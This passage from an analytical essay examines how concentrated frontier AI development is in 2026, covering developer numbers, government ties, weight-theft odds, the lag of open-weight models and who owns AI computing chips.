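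The pressure to sell may also weaken as AI gets better at research, because a developer might gain more by keeping its best model to build the next one. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its AI to improve its AI. A safety rule that only delayed releases would make the problem worse, since the developer's staff could keep using a model that nobody else had. Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model helps build its successor, which would at least restrict the most important internal use.

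Fewer developers could also mean closer ties between each one and the government. Hadshar and Davidson reason that a government has limited attention, with only one president, so it will work more closely with each project if there are fewer. Several developers already have close ties to the government. In June 2026, OpenAI was discussing a possible US government stake in the company, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

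*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon earlier that year over military use of its models. A government can tolerate such a refusal if another developer will supply it, but the refusal then achieves less. If Anthropic were the only supplier, it could halt a military programme by refusing, and the government would have a much stronger motive to take control of the company.

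Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The three developers known to be near the frontier in November 2026 are enough for that, but a government that wants three providers would have no spare. The licensing-and-hiring deals contributed only slightly to this shortage. If Inflection had stayed independent and kept up, governments would have had one more possible supplier and one more team able to examine other developers' models.

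### The case for fewer holders

Each additional developer also gives thieves another place to steal a dangerous model. If each developer had an independent 5% chance a year of having its model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 34% with eight developers and 23% with five. With fewer developers, fewer executives would be in a position to misuse a frontier model, but any who did would also face fewer rivals with comparable systems.

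Thieves would probably concentrate on the remaining developers. If the risk to each of the five rose from 5% to 8%, the chance of at least one theft would return to 34%. But a buyer like Google can spend far more on security than a startup like Adept could, so moving a team to the buyer may better protect the team's future models even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Large buyers are also usually publicly traded, so they must disclose information to investors that a startup can keep private. OpenAI said that some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company, and gave this as a reason to delay its listing. Going public would also require it to reveal its finances, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed details of its voting rules and supply contracts that a private company could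 have kept confidential.

These disclosure duties exist to protect investors, so they mostly cover what could affect the share price. Adept's reported licence fee of $25 million was trivial for Amazon, and a listed company can redirect or end a research programme of that size without disclosing it. Larger agreements can also be missing from filings. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but did not mention it in any of its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. After a licensing-and-hiring deal, a team's work may therefore become harder to follow, even though its new employer discloses far more than the startup did.

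### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer decide who uses them. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, June 2026). At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, that gap is a little under five points. Many businesses could accept a model that far behind if no supplier could withdraw it.

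The short lag also weakens the argument for having few holders of dangerous models. If anyone can download an equally capable model four months later, excellent security at five companies delays misuse by only four months. The delay would be longer if open-weight developers held back the models they considered most dangerous.

A four-month lead might be enough for someone planning to seize power. That figure also compares only released models, so a company that uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it is about seven months ahead of what the public can download. If AI begins to improve faster, the same seven months would mean a larger gap in capability.

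Someone also has to pay for the next open model, and a company that published its last model can keep the next one private. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish some of the strongest open models, and Nvidia hopes to compete with them using Poolside's team. The public's independence from closed developers therefore depends on whether a few other firms keep funding and publishing models, and on having enough chips to run them.

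### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most because it designs its own chips. The five companies' share grew even as researchers founded dozens of new labs that hoped to use this capacity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used in December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column follows Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

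| Developer | Capacity used | Share of the five | Main owners of that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 16% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% | SpaceX |

The effective number of developers among these five is about 4.5, so by this measure they were close to equal. The estimates are rough, with a 90% range for Google DeepMind of 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic used almost half of the total but own very little of the hardware. Before SpaceX took it over, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the chips it used.

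The owner of a data centre can raise a tenant's price, refuse to renew the contract or serve its own lab first, though it can't tell the tenant what to train. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX, a competitor, could therefore take away part of Anthropic's computing power within three months. Anthropic has spread the risk by committing $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, thezvi reports.

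New labs do little to reduce this control, because most will have to rent chips from the same owners. They can still find capacity, since Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most of the world's AI chips were not serving the top frontier labs. Epoch thinks those labs may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, new labs would have to outbid them.

Governments can also use this concentration. The US government could go to a handful of chip owners to stop a dangerous training run, without having to find and inspect every lab. It could also use those companies to cut off a developer that refused to work for it.
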